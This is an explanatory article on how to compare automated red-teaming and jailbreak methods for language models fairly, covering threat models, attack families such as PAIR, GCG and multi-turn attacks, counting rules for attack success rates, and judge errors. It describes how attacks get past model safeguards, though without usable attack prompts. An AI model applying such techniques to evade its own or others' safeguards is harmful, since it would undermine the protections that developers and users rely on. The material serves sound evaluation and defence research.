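# Choosing fair baselines for claims that an automated red-teaming method works better

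## Baselines and claims of improvement in automated red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. In AI systems, the faults are mostly outputs that the developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for a crime or somebody's private data, and the attack is usually text. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). VentureBeat quotes that paper as defining red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

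Automated red teaming uses a program, often another language model, to search for faults in a model. Researchers usually automate the search to cover more inputs. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people find serious faults but explore only a small part of what a user could type, and that other testers have trouble repeating their work. Papers in this field typically propose a new method and claim that it works better than older ones. The strength of that claim depends on which older methods the researchers ran and what they allowed each one to do.

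### The parts of a test

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot about detective novels and has instructed it never to reveal the culprit. To find out how reliably the chatbot obeys, a librarian picks 100 novels and writes one plain request for each, asking who did it.

The target is the chatbot, including its model, settings, standing instructions (the system prompt) and any filters around it. A second language model, the attacker model, rewrites each request in ways that might get around the rule. The judge decides whether a response counts as a success. In this example, a short script that looks for the culprit's name would be enough. For real harmful requests, the judge may be a person, a rule or a model, and the decision is much harder. Each response the target generates is one target call, even if it is a refusal.

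A rewritten request that makes the target reveal the name is a jailbreak, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as a prompt from the system's own user that is meant to get around restrictions on the output. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the target will read while working for the user. In the library example, that material might be a planted book review.

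If the judge finds the culprit's name for 40 of the 100 novels, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the term is a little misleading, because the rate normally counts goals reached, and an attacker may make many attempts at each goal. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) instead defines ASR as the share of all inputs that produce a failure. If the librarian allows ten attempts per novel, and 60 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 40 novels, her ASR is 40% by the first definition and 6% by the second.

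A fair comparison needs a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Someone using the public chat window has less access than a contractor with a copy of the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how any output depends on the input. Black-box attackers can only send inputs. Some see the scores that the model gives to possible outputs, and others see only the final text.

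### How the methods search

Automated methods differ mainly in how they arrive at the next prompt to try.

- Fixed templates put every request into the same human-written pattern, or apply the same rule to its wording, whatever the target answers. They need only a way to send text to the target, but the developer can block a pattern once somebody has identified it, as *ECHO* (2026) observes.
- Random sampling sends a request many times, with or without small random changes to the wording, and keeps any response that the judge accepts. It needs query access (the ability to send inputs and see outputs), a judge and, if the wording stays the same, a target whose responses vary from call to call.
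- Refinement by an attacker model, as in the widely used methods PAIR and TAP, is a loop in which the attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's response or a score for it, and revises. It needs query access and a language model that does not refuse to write attacks, which most safety-trained models do, according to *ATTCK-R* (2026).
- Gradient-based optimisation, of which GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the standard example, uses the internals of a model to work out which small changes to a prompt would make a compliant answer more likely. It needs the target's weights, or else the weights of a substitute model on which the attacker prepares prompts to try on the real target, an arrangement that *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes among its attacks.
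- Trained attackers are language models whose own weights a developer has adjusted for the job, often by rewarding successful attacks. The training needs models to practise on, a judge good enough to supply the reward and a lot of computation, while the finished attacker can work with query access alone.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts, alters or combines them, and carries the best into the next round. It needs query access and some score to rank the prompts by, and certain versions also draw on the target's internals.
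- Multi-turn conversation spreads the attack over several messages and chooses each one in the light of the previous response. It needs a target that keeps the history of the conversation and, in automated versions, usually an attacker model to write the messages.

These families overlap, and researchers divide them differently. *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026) counts AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and TAP among the evolutionary methods. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts attacks by their main mechanism, groups AutoDAN with methods that exploit the model's internal signals, GPTFuzzer with templates, and TAP with attacks that a language model writes. *Evolving Jailbreaks* also introduces its group as black-box strategies, while *SoK* lists AutoDAN as needing full white-box access. A claim to have beaten "evolutionary methods" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name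 the methods and state what access each one had.

### Four meanings of "works better"

A baseline is an existing or simpler method that researchers run alongside a new one, so that the gap between the two results measures what the new method adds. A number copied from an older paper rarely provides that measurement. In its review of earlier work, *REPRO* (2026) lists success rates of 80–95% for GCG on open-weight targets, up to 97.6% for AutoDAN-Turbo (an agent that accumulates a library of strategies) and up to 100% for KDA (a model that learned from several other attackers). Readers can't rank the three methods from these figures because the targets differ and the "up to" figures are best cases.

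Which baseline to run depends on the claim, and "works better" can stand for at least four of them.

The most common claim is a higher attack success rate (ASR). *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) presents a method in which a coding agent rewrites whole attack programs instead of single prompts, and reports an average ASR 17.0 points above the strongest baseline on models held out from development. A claim like this needs a comparison with the strongest older method that the same threat model permits, using the same requests, target and judge. Beating a weak method by 17 points would be much less interesting, so a reviewer should check whether the baseline was in fact the strongest available.

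A claim that a method is more efficient needs a different baseline, namely the most efficient method that reaches the same level of success. Comparing a new method with GCG can make it look efficient because GCG uses so many queries. Nasr and colleagues give its usual setting as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). A new method could use a tenth of that and still need far more queries than a fixed template. To measure success separately from efficiency, researchers usually give each method the same budget.

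Variety also matters, because a developer who wants to repair a system, or to train it against attacks, gets little from a thousand versions of one trick. OpenAI, describing its own research from 2024, wrote that automated red teamers had often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work. A method built only to raise ASR is a weak baseline for variety, since its designers never aimed for it. A fair baseline is another method designed for variety, and researchers should compare only the successful attacks of each, because a program that emits random text will beat almost any method if failed attacks count. This comparison can be difficult to arrange. *AutoPI* (2026), which uses a published classification of prompt injections to look for substantially different attacks, objects that developers of frontier systems judge diversity by inspection or use unpublished lists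 of strategies, so nobody can compare coverage across methods.

A claim that an automated method does better than people needs a human baseline. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges and found a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches against 47.6% for manual ones. Only 5.2% of the users had automated anything. Users were not randomly assigned to an approach, so part of the gap may come from more skilled users being more willing to write a program. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues reported on a competition with over 500 participants in which human attackers succeeded in every scenario tested. Human results depend heavily on who the people are and on the time and access they get.

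One announcement can contain several of these claims. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a trained attacker that OpenAI uses to find prompt injections before release. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios that OpenAI had not used in training, while human red teamers succeeded in 13%. In a separate test on ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used tokens more efficiently than GPT-5.5, a general model that OpenAI had merely prompted to act as an attacker. The prompted model is a sensible baseline for finding out what the special training added, which the human comparison can't show, but it provides no evidence about how GPT-Red compares with people. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, so a claim that GPT-Red uses less computation in total would have to include that training.

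### From 0.65 against 0.40 to "superior"

Chouldechova and colleagues use a hypothetical to separate what researchers observe from what they conclude. A team tests a new jailbreaking method and an existing one on the same system. The new method gets an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.65, and the existing one gets 0.40.

The team has observed only that the judge accepted the new method's results more often for these requests, with the target in this configuration. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a descriptive statement, and it isn't open to dispute. In the library, it would mean that one method extracted 65 culprits and the other 40.

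The team will also want to claim that the new method would succeed more often on requests they did not test. This is an inferential claim about each method's probability of success over the whole class of requests that matters, under a stated threat model. The two ASRs only estimate these probabilities, which nobody observes directly. The quality of the estimates depends partly on the number of requests, since 0.65 against 0.40 could be 13 and 8 successes out of 20, or 650 and 400 out of 1,000. It also depends on whether the tested requests resemble the wider class.

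Calling the new method superior is an evaluative claim, which needs still more support. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. Even if the difference is real, a doctor would ask about side effects and price before calling the treatment better. For a red-teaming method, the corresponding questions are what access it needs, what it costs to run and whether its successes matter.

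They use this to derive two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing. Red-teaming papers violate it when they count success within many attempts for one method and on a single response for the other, which is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The second, measurement validity, requires each ASR to measure the quantity it stands for, which fails if, say, the judge makes more mistakes on one method's outputs. Even a perfect measurement can have no bearing on safety, as would happen if a team defined an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus".

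The same paper acknowledges that some red teaming doesn't need a baseline. If the librarian only wants to know whether the chatbot can leak an ending, one working prompt is enough to show that it can. She needs a baseline when she claims that one way of looking for leaks is better than another.

### Who relies on these claims

Developers choosing a test tool are the most obvious audience, and much of what they read comes from vendors. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reported that the company's strategies raised the ASR from a baseline of 4.3% to 61.0% in single messages and 78.5% over several turns. This is useful evidence that the strategies work better than no strategy, but a developer deciding between two tools needs the other tool as the baseline.

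Defence developers rely on attack claims less directly, when they choose which attacks to test against. If they choose a method with an inflated reputation, a weak defence can look strong. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one and reached an ASR above 90% for most, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One of the starker cases was Spotlighting, which marks trusted text with special delimiters. Its ASR was as low as 1% against a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% against an adaptive search.

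Readers of safety reports face the same problem with less information. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), the document that accompanies a model's release, OpenAI states that it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used its latest internal attackers to check that the model had become more robust. A low success rate is reassuring only if the attacker is strong, and outsiders cannot compare an internal attacker with their own baselines.

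Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish comparable prompt-injection results. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in June 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 on four kinds of task, some of them at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, on one kind of task, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

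## What red-teaming papers compare against

Researchers who propose a new method also choose its baselines, and their choices vary widely. Four papers published between March 2025 and June 2026 illustrate the range. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that reads papers about attacks, implements the promising ones and learns which combinations work. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) uses an attacker model that talks to the target for up to five turns and changes its approach after each refusal. *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for realistic programming requests that lead coding assistants to write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives an AI agent ordinary tasks that expose it to prompt injections hidden in its emails, documents and search results,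 so that the developer can find them before release.

These are hand-picked papers about different kinds of target, so the table shows what sorts of comparison get published but not how common each sort is.

| | Zhou and colleagues, AutoRedTeamer | Reddy and colleagues, AutoAdv | Xu and colleagues, ASTRA | He and colleagues, PI-Hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | PAIR, TAP, Rainbow Teaming, AutoDAN-Turbo and three fixed-prompt attacks | Its own single-turn version | The team's system from an earlier tournament round; a simpler search algorithm in simulation | One unnamed agent that explores the target freely |
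| Source of baseline numbers | Main text doesn't state | Own runs | Own earlier results and simulation | Own runs |
| Budget, new method against baselines | 9–16 model calls per request plus 82 in preparation, against 3–762 plus up to 60,000 | Up to 5 turns against 1 | Equal numbers of conversations in the simulation | 5 starting queries and 10 rounds, against an amount the main text doesn't state |
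| Attacker model | Mixtral-8x22B, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing attack code | Grok-3-mini | A system of several language-model agents | Main text doesn't name it |
| Judge | GPT-4o with a published grading prompt | GPT-4o-mini with a published rubric | A small model that the team trained | Precision and recall for hidden injections |
| Repeated sampling | No | No | Not in the main comparisons | No |
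| Human attackers | No, but one baseline is an expert's prompt | No, but human-written examples guide the attacker | Not in the main comparisons | No |

### New methods measured against themselves

AutoAdv had an attack success rate of 86% on Llama 3.1 8B with up to five turns, and 35% with one. This is useful to a developer whose own tests stop after a single message. But some of the increase would come from having five tries, whatever the method. If each attempt independently had a 35% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so five separate attempts would probably succeed less often than that, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the conversation and how much from the extra attempts. Reddy and colleagues mention earlier attacks with reported success rates of 89% and 87.62%, but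 ran neither.

*ASTRA* grew out of a tournament in which some teams defended coding assistants and others attacked them. Its main baseline is the attacking team's own system from the previous round, a bandit algorithm that gradually shifts its attempts towards the categories of prompt that have worked best so far. Against one defender, the team's ASR rose from 22% to over 90% on requests for cyberattack guidance but fell by about 20% on requests for code. The team attributes the fall to errors by its own judge.

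Two rounds of a tournament are difficult to compare because the defenders may have changed their systems in between, in which case the gap would reflect changes on both sides. The team also had to work out which defender was which by matching the wording of their refusals.

A simulation in the same paper makes a cleaner comparison. It modeled 30 types of prompt using success rates from the tournament, and gave ASTRA's search and a bandit algorithm the same number of conversations. ASTRA found weaknesses faster within the first 100 to 300 conversations, but with a larger budget the two reached similar success rates. This is evidence that ASTRA's search is more efficient at small budgets, but little evidence that it finds more in the end.

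The team had a reason to prefer its own system to published attacks. It had reimplemented 17 of them and found that the latest defences, including its own, stopped them easily, so the attacks would be weak baselines. A paper that leaves out published methods for this reason should include the test results behind that decision.

The abstract of *PI-Hunter* refers to "strong automated red-teaming baselines", but its main experiments compare against a single agent that explores the target without a set procedure. A suitable published baseline was harder to find than usual because most existing tools create attacks, while PI-Hunter looks for attacks that somebody else has planted.

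The size of PI-Hunter's advantage depends a lot on the target. On one benchmark, under the strongest attack, it raised the share of compromised sources found from 25.5% to 83.4% when the agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 51.6% to 68.1% on Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method, help explain where the advantage comes from. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plain agent used as the baseline found 34.8% of the compromised sources and the full method found 48.0%. With generic starting queries instead of ones tailored to each source, PI-Hunter found only 19.2%, less than the plain agent. Giving the plain agent the same tailored queries would be an informative further baseline.

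### The same familiar attacks

Zhou and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the four. They tested AutoRedTeamer and seven other attacks on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with four models as targets. The caption of their results table states that AutoRedTeamer has a higher ASR at a lower cost for all models, which isn't quite what the numbers show:

| Target | AutoRedTeamer | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR | TAP | Expert's fixed prompt |
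|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 67% | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 76% | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% | 96% | 81% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 14% |

AutoRedTeamer is clearly ahead on two targets, level on one and behind on GPT-4o. The efficiency claim depends on whether preparation is counted, because AutoDAN-Turbo needed fewer calls per request on three of the four models but 60,000 calls to prepare. The expert's prompt needs no search, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it beat every automated baseline.

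This prompt and PAIR are also in the library of attacks that AutoRedTeamer starts with. Part of the table therefore compares the system with some of its own components, which is a good test of whether combining them helps but is less informative about how the system compares with rival ones.

PAIR and TAP, both from 2023, are common baselines. Both are among the seven attacks in a 2024 benchmark described below, and PAIR is among the 13 that Xu, Hu and colleagues reran in 2026 for their survey *SoK*. Older attacks can still be strong baselines. The strongest attack in *SoK*, averaged over ten target models, was ReNeLLM, a 2023 method that uses a language model to rewrite requests and place them inside harmless-looking tasks. PAIR outperformed AutoDAN-Turbo, which dates from 2024. Best-of-N, also from 2024, averaged only 18.1%.

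The averages hide large differences between targets. The table below gives the ASR of five of the 13 attacks, including the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker.

| Target in *SoK* | ReNeLLM | ActorBreaker | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 73.0% | 15.5% | 47.5% | 31.5% |
| o1-mini | 68.5% | 53.0% | 9.0% | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.5% | 35.5% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 18.5% |
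| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.0% | 25.0% | 64.0% | 54.5% | 11.5% |
| Average of all ten targets | 66.6% | 61.4% | 52.2% | 50.2% | 40.2% |

ReNeLLM never succeeds against Qwen2.5-Max, and GPTFuzzer hardly does better against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Relying on one or two well-known methods as baselines is therefore risky. The safest approach is to run several and compare the new method with whichever does best on each target.

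*SoK* doesn't establish which method is best for a given budget. On one target, the average number of tokens used per attack ranged from 889 to 444,005. The targets are also old, so the ranking may be different on current models.

### What reviews found in 2024

Three studies from 2024 documented problems with how researchers tested attacks at the time. The first, on exaggerated success, was *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* by Souly and colleagues. It showed that many test sets contained vague or unanswerable requests and that many judges gave too much credit to poor answers. It also found that some attacks made the target less capable, so that it complied but gave a worse answer. In the library example, the chatbot would agree to reveal the culprit and then name the wrong person. A judge that only checks for a refusal would count this as a success, so it can make a method that damages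 the answers look better than one that doesn't. StrongREJECT is a set of well-defined requests with an automated grader that considers the quality of the answer as well as whether the target refused.

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found no agreement on how to judge success. Researchers used human annotators, searched responses for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", prompted a chat model to decide, or used a text classifier. Phrase matching was the second most common approach, although a target can refuse in words that aren't on the list. Some researchers kept using it so they could compare their results with those of well-known older attacks that had used it.

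The same team tested 22 automated judges on 50 attempts that people had labelled, 31 of them as successful. The judges' accuracy ranged from 38% to 90%. A judge that labelled every attempt a success would have scored 62%, and nine of the 22 did worse. The phrase list from the original GCG paper scored 64%. All 50 attempts came from one attack on one model, so the exact ranking of the judges may not hold elsewhere. But the range is wide enough that it is unsafe to compare success rates from papers that used different judges.

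The third study, *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024), listed the other settings researchers had used to test nine attacks. Budgets ranged from 1 to 1,000 queries, and attacker models ranged from small open models to GPT-4. Some researchers had kept the target's safety instructions and others had removed them.

Xu, Liu and Liu then built a benchmark, JailTrickBench, to measure how much such choices matter. When they added safety instructions to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, AutoDAN's ASR fell from 90% to 64% and PAIR's from 68% to 32%. On Llama 2 7B, the same change reduced both rates to zero. They also ran PAIR in two configurations against the same target. It succeeded on 16% of the requests with a small open model as the attacker and 20 queries, and on 80% with GPT-4 as the attacker and 100 queries. Most of that gap probably comes from the attacker model, because extra queries alone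 made little difference to PAIR in a separate test.

Readers can learn little about how strong a baseline was from its name alone. Two papers can both report beating PAIR even if PAIR's success rate was five times as high in one paper as in the other.

### What has changed since

The judges have changed most. None of the four recent papers in the first table relies on phrase matching, and better automated judges are available. *SoK* compared several automated judges with human labels. The best one, which uses multiple model agents to examine each response, gave an ASR within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. Llama Guard, the most accurate judge in the 2024 test, was off by 8.33 points but was much cheaper to run.

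Researchers still don't share a standard for measuring success, however, and the four papers each use a different measure. Even measures with the same name can differ. AutoAdv's judge follows the StrongREJECT rubric, but it runs on a different model from the original grader, combines the scores with adjustable weights, and applies its own threshold. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and concluded that the judging systems lacked criteria specific to each request, which led to misleading conclusions about how well the attacks worked.

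Other reviews suggest that the problem goes beyond judges. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argued that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation can sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks fairly. *SoK* found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by ASR alone. In *SoK*'s own tests, ReNeLLM had the highest average ASR, but its results also varied the most across repeated runs on the same question. A single success rate would not show that variation.

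*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026) checked 72 papers on language models in security research for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 16% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. The review covered security research in general, so it doesn't measure how often red-teaming papers choose poor baselines. One of the pitfalls does affect red-teaming papers directly, because quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, can greatly change how often jailbreaks succeed. A baseline tested on a quantised copy of a model may therefore not be comparable with a new method tested on the original.

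Running older attacks has become easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) introduces a system that turns published descriptions of attacks into working modules and tests them in the same framework. This removes much of the engineering work that used to discourage researchers from rerunning baselines. *Jailbreak Foundry* acknowledges that the system could also make known attacks easier to misuse.

### Reasons for the usual practice

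There are good reasons to run a baseline with the settings its inventors published. They know the method best, and a competitor who changes the settings may weaken it, accidentally or deliberately. In the *Bag of Tricks* experiments, unsuitable settings made attacks much weaker. Using the published settings also lets readers compare a new result with older ones.

A baseline attack's default settings suit the targets it was developed on, and may understate how well it works on others. In one of the JailTrickBench tests, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with its default 20-token suffix and on 60% with a 70-token suffix. A new method could easily have beaten GCG with the default suffix and still lost to GCG with the longer one.

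Cost is the other main defence. JailTrickBench's 354 experiments took about 55,000 GPU hours and $65,000, or roughly $180 per experiment, which a company can afford but a small team often can't. Reddy and colleagues, for instance, ran all of AutoAdv's experiments from a personal computer through commercial services.

But this argument only justifies leaving out the expensive baselines. AutoAdv ran five-turn conversations, and five separate attempts at each request would have cost about as much. A fixed prompt would have cost even less. If a team can't afford to run a strong competing method on every target, it can run the comparison on fewer targets and limit its claim to those.

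A lack of public code is seldom an obstacle to using an attack as a baseline at present, since 28 of the 34 attacks that *SoK* lists have public code. This could change if researchers follow *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which recommends against publishing exact attack prompts, reusable templates, automation code and detailed configurations. It argues that such material helps attackers, and that developers might train against the known examples without making their systems safer in general. It recommends keeping the material in secure storage and showing it to authorised auditors and trusted reviewers. Those reviewers could then check a reported success rate, but a competing team without access would have to rebuild the method from its description before using it as a baseline.

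## Make the two success rates measure the same thing

A method's ASR depends on the test as well as on the attack. Before running anything, a researcher should therefore write down five things and apply them to both methods:

- the threat model, including the attacker's access and any limit on what a prompt may look like
- the requests
- the target's settings, such as its version, system prompt, filters and temperature (how much randomness goes into its choice of words)
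- the judge, with its version, instructions and threshold for success
- the counting rule, which turns the judge's verdicts on individual responses into one rate

The order matters because someone who picks a judge or a counting rule after seeing the results can easily pick the one that favors the new method, even without meaning to.

These choices can decide which method wins. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on small open models. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of 50 requests, while DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, succeeded on 32%. The team then allowed DeepInception five responses per request instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The number of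 responses probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack also lost four of its five starting points.

### The two conditions in symbols

The two conditions of Chouldechova and colleagues, conceptual coherence and measurement validity, are easier to apply in symbols. Let P be a request from D, the whole class of requests that matters. The method turns P into a prompt, and the target gives a response R. Let s(R, P) be 1 if the response is a real success and 0 if it isn't. With one response per request, the method's true success rate is

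α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1], for P drawn from D.

The researcher estimates α from n requests and a judge J, which stands in for s:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ).

Conceptual coherence requires the two methods' true rates to use the same s, D and counting rule. Measurement validity requires the n requests to represent D, and J to agree with s closely enough for both methods. If either condition fails, testing more requests only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

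Some requests used to test attacks may not be harmful in the first place. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier evaluation. They concluded that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy in one case, might violate it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. Several of the requests only asked whether the model could do something. A target may answer such requests whatever the attack, which raises both success rates and can hide a difference between the methods. A researcher can catch many of them by sending every request without an attack and reading the ones the target answers.

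### 392 chances against one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others. It introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the target model's decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

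For each request, Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. GCG ran for 500 steps, and the judge ruled on a single response to the final prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues replicated the attack, letting the judge itself do the choosing made only a modest difference. So the two numbers are roughly estimates of

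- α for Generation Exploitation = Pr[at least one of 392 responses succeeds]
- α for GCG = Pr[one response succeeds].

The effect of the extra chances is easy to calculate. Suppose that each response to a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and K responses all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

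1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one response, 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. The same attack would therefore score about 1% under the rule for GCG and 98% under the rule for Generation Exploitation.

Counting any success among 392 responses is legitimate if the threat model lets the attacker try that often, but only one of the methods benefited from this rule. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. GCG produces a candidate prompt at each of its 500 steps, so the researchers could collect one response to each of 392 candidates and count a success if any response succeeds. They could also judge one response from each method, provided they chose the decoding setting for Generation Exploitation without looking at the test results.

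### Choosing and naming the counting rule

The formula applies to one request at a time, and requests differ in difficulty. Two methods can each succeed on 10% of single attempts but have very different success rates after ten. A method with a 10% chance per attempt on every request will succeed on about 65% of requests within ten attempts, while one that always succeeds on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest will still be at 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they resampled plain requests, since higher temperatures raised success within 49 attempts much more than success on a single attempt.

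The ranking of two methods can therefore reverse as K grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares random changes to a prompt's letters with ADV-LLM, a trained attacker, on GPT-4.1-mini. The random changes succeeded less often than ADV-LLM with one attempt, but more often with 15. With 1,000 attempts, they succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A researcher who chooses K after seeing such results can choose which method wins, so K should come from the threat model.

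A researcher who has stored n attempts at a request, c of them successful, can estimate success within any smaller number k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an unbiased estimator from earlier research on code generation:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With 2 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, it is 45%. Putting p = 2/20 into the earlier formula gives 41%, which is too low on average because p is itself an estimate. The researcher then averages the results over all requests.

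Repeated attempts at a request also need a real chance of producing different responses. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run that made a hundred attempts at each request with the same prompt, the target's temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, so the responses could differ only through small irregularities in how the server processed each attempt. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts and reporting the median across requests.

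Finally, a paper needs to state its counting rule in full, because the usual names for these rules are ambiguous. Suppose the librarian tries three fixed templates once on each of 100 novels. The first reveals the culprit in 40 novels, the second in 35 and the third in 30. At least one template works on 60 of the novels, and all three work on 12.

| Counting rule | Librarian's result |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 35% |
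| Best single template | 40% |
| Any template works | 60% |
| Every template works | 12% |

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* lists the first and third rules as versions of ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for both the second and the third. *The Great Pretender* (2026) applies the strictest rule to repeated attempts, to measure how reliably an attack works. The 40% is also slightly inflated, because the librarian picked the best template using the same novels she scored it on. Testing that template on new novels would give a fairer figure.

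### When the judge errs more on one method

Even with identical counting rules, the judge can favour one method. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it accepts by mistake. If a method really succeeds on a share α of requests, its expected score with one response per request is

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

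The first term covers the successes that the judge catches, and the second the failures that it lets through.

In the library, the judge is a script that looks for the culprit's name. Suppose methods A and B each really extract 30 culprits out of 100. When A fails, the chatbot usually refuses. When B fails, the chatbot often lists every character in the novel, which includes the culprit's name but gives nothing away. The script accepts 90% of the real leaks from both methods, but only 5% of A's failures and 25% of B's:

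- A: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.305
- B: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.445

B seems to be 14 points better, although the two methods are equally effective.

A judge that is equally accurate on both methods can still give them different success rates when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two targets, each with a true rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first target, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The same arithmetic applies to two attacks on one target.

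Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme gap between judges for an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate over three targets was 96.0% when the judge looked for refusal phrases, the highest of the eight attacks, and 2.7% when a language model applied the StrongREJECT rubric, the lowest. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor an answer. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't checked the StrongREJECT judge against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true rate, but it is surely closer than 96.0%.

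Repeated attempts increase the chance that a judge's error is counted as a success. If the target never complies with a request but the judge wrongly accepts 1% of its responses, the K-attempt formula gives a 98% chance of at least one false success in 392 attempts, assuming the errors are independent. This may partly explain a result in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

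### Checking the judge on each method

Citing a judge's published accuracy is not enough. The accuracy of the HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, depends heavily on the responses it grades. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) reports that it agreed with people on 92% of 2,000 responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports 88.3% on a different set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its accuracy on responses to plain requests was as low as 45% for one target and reached 58% for another.

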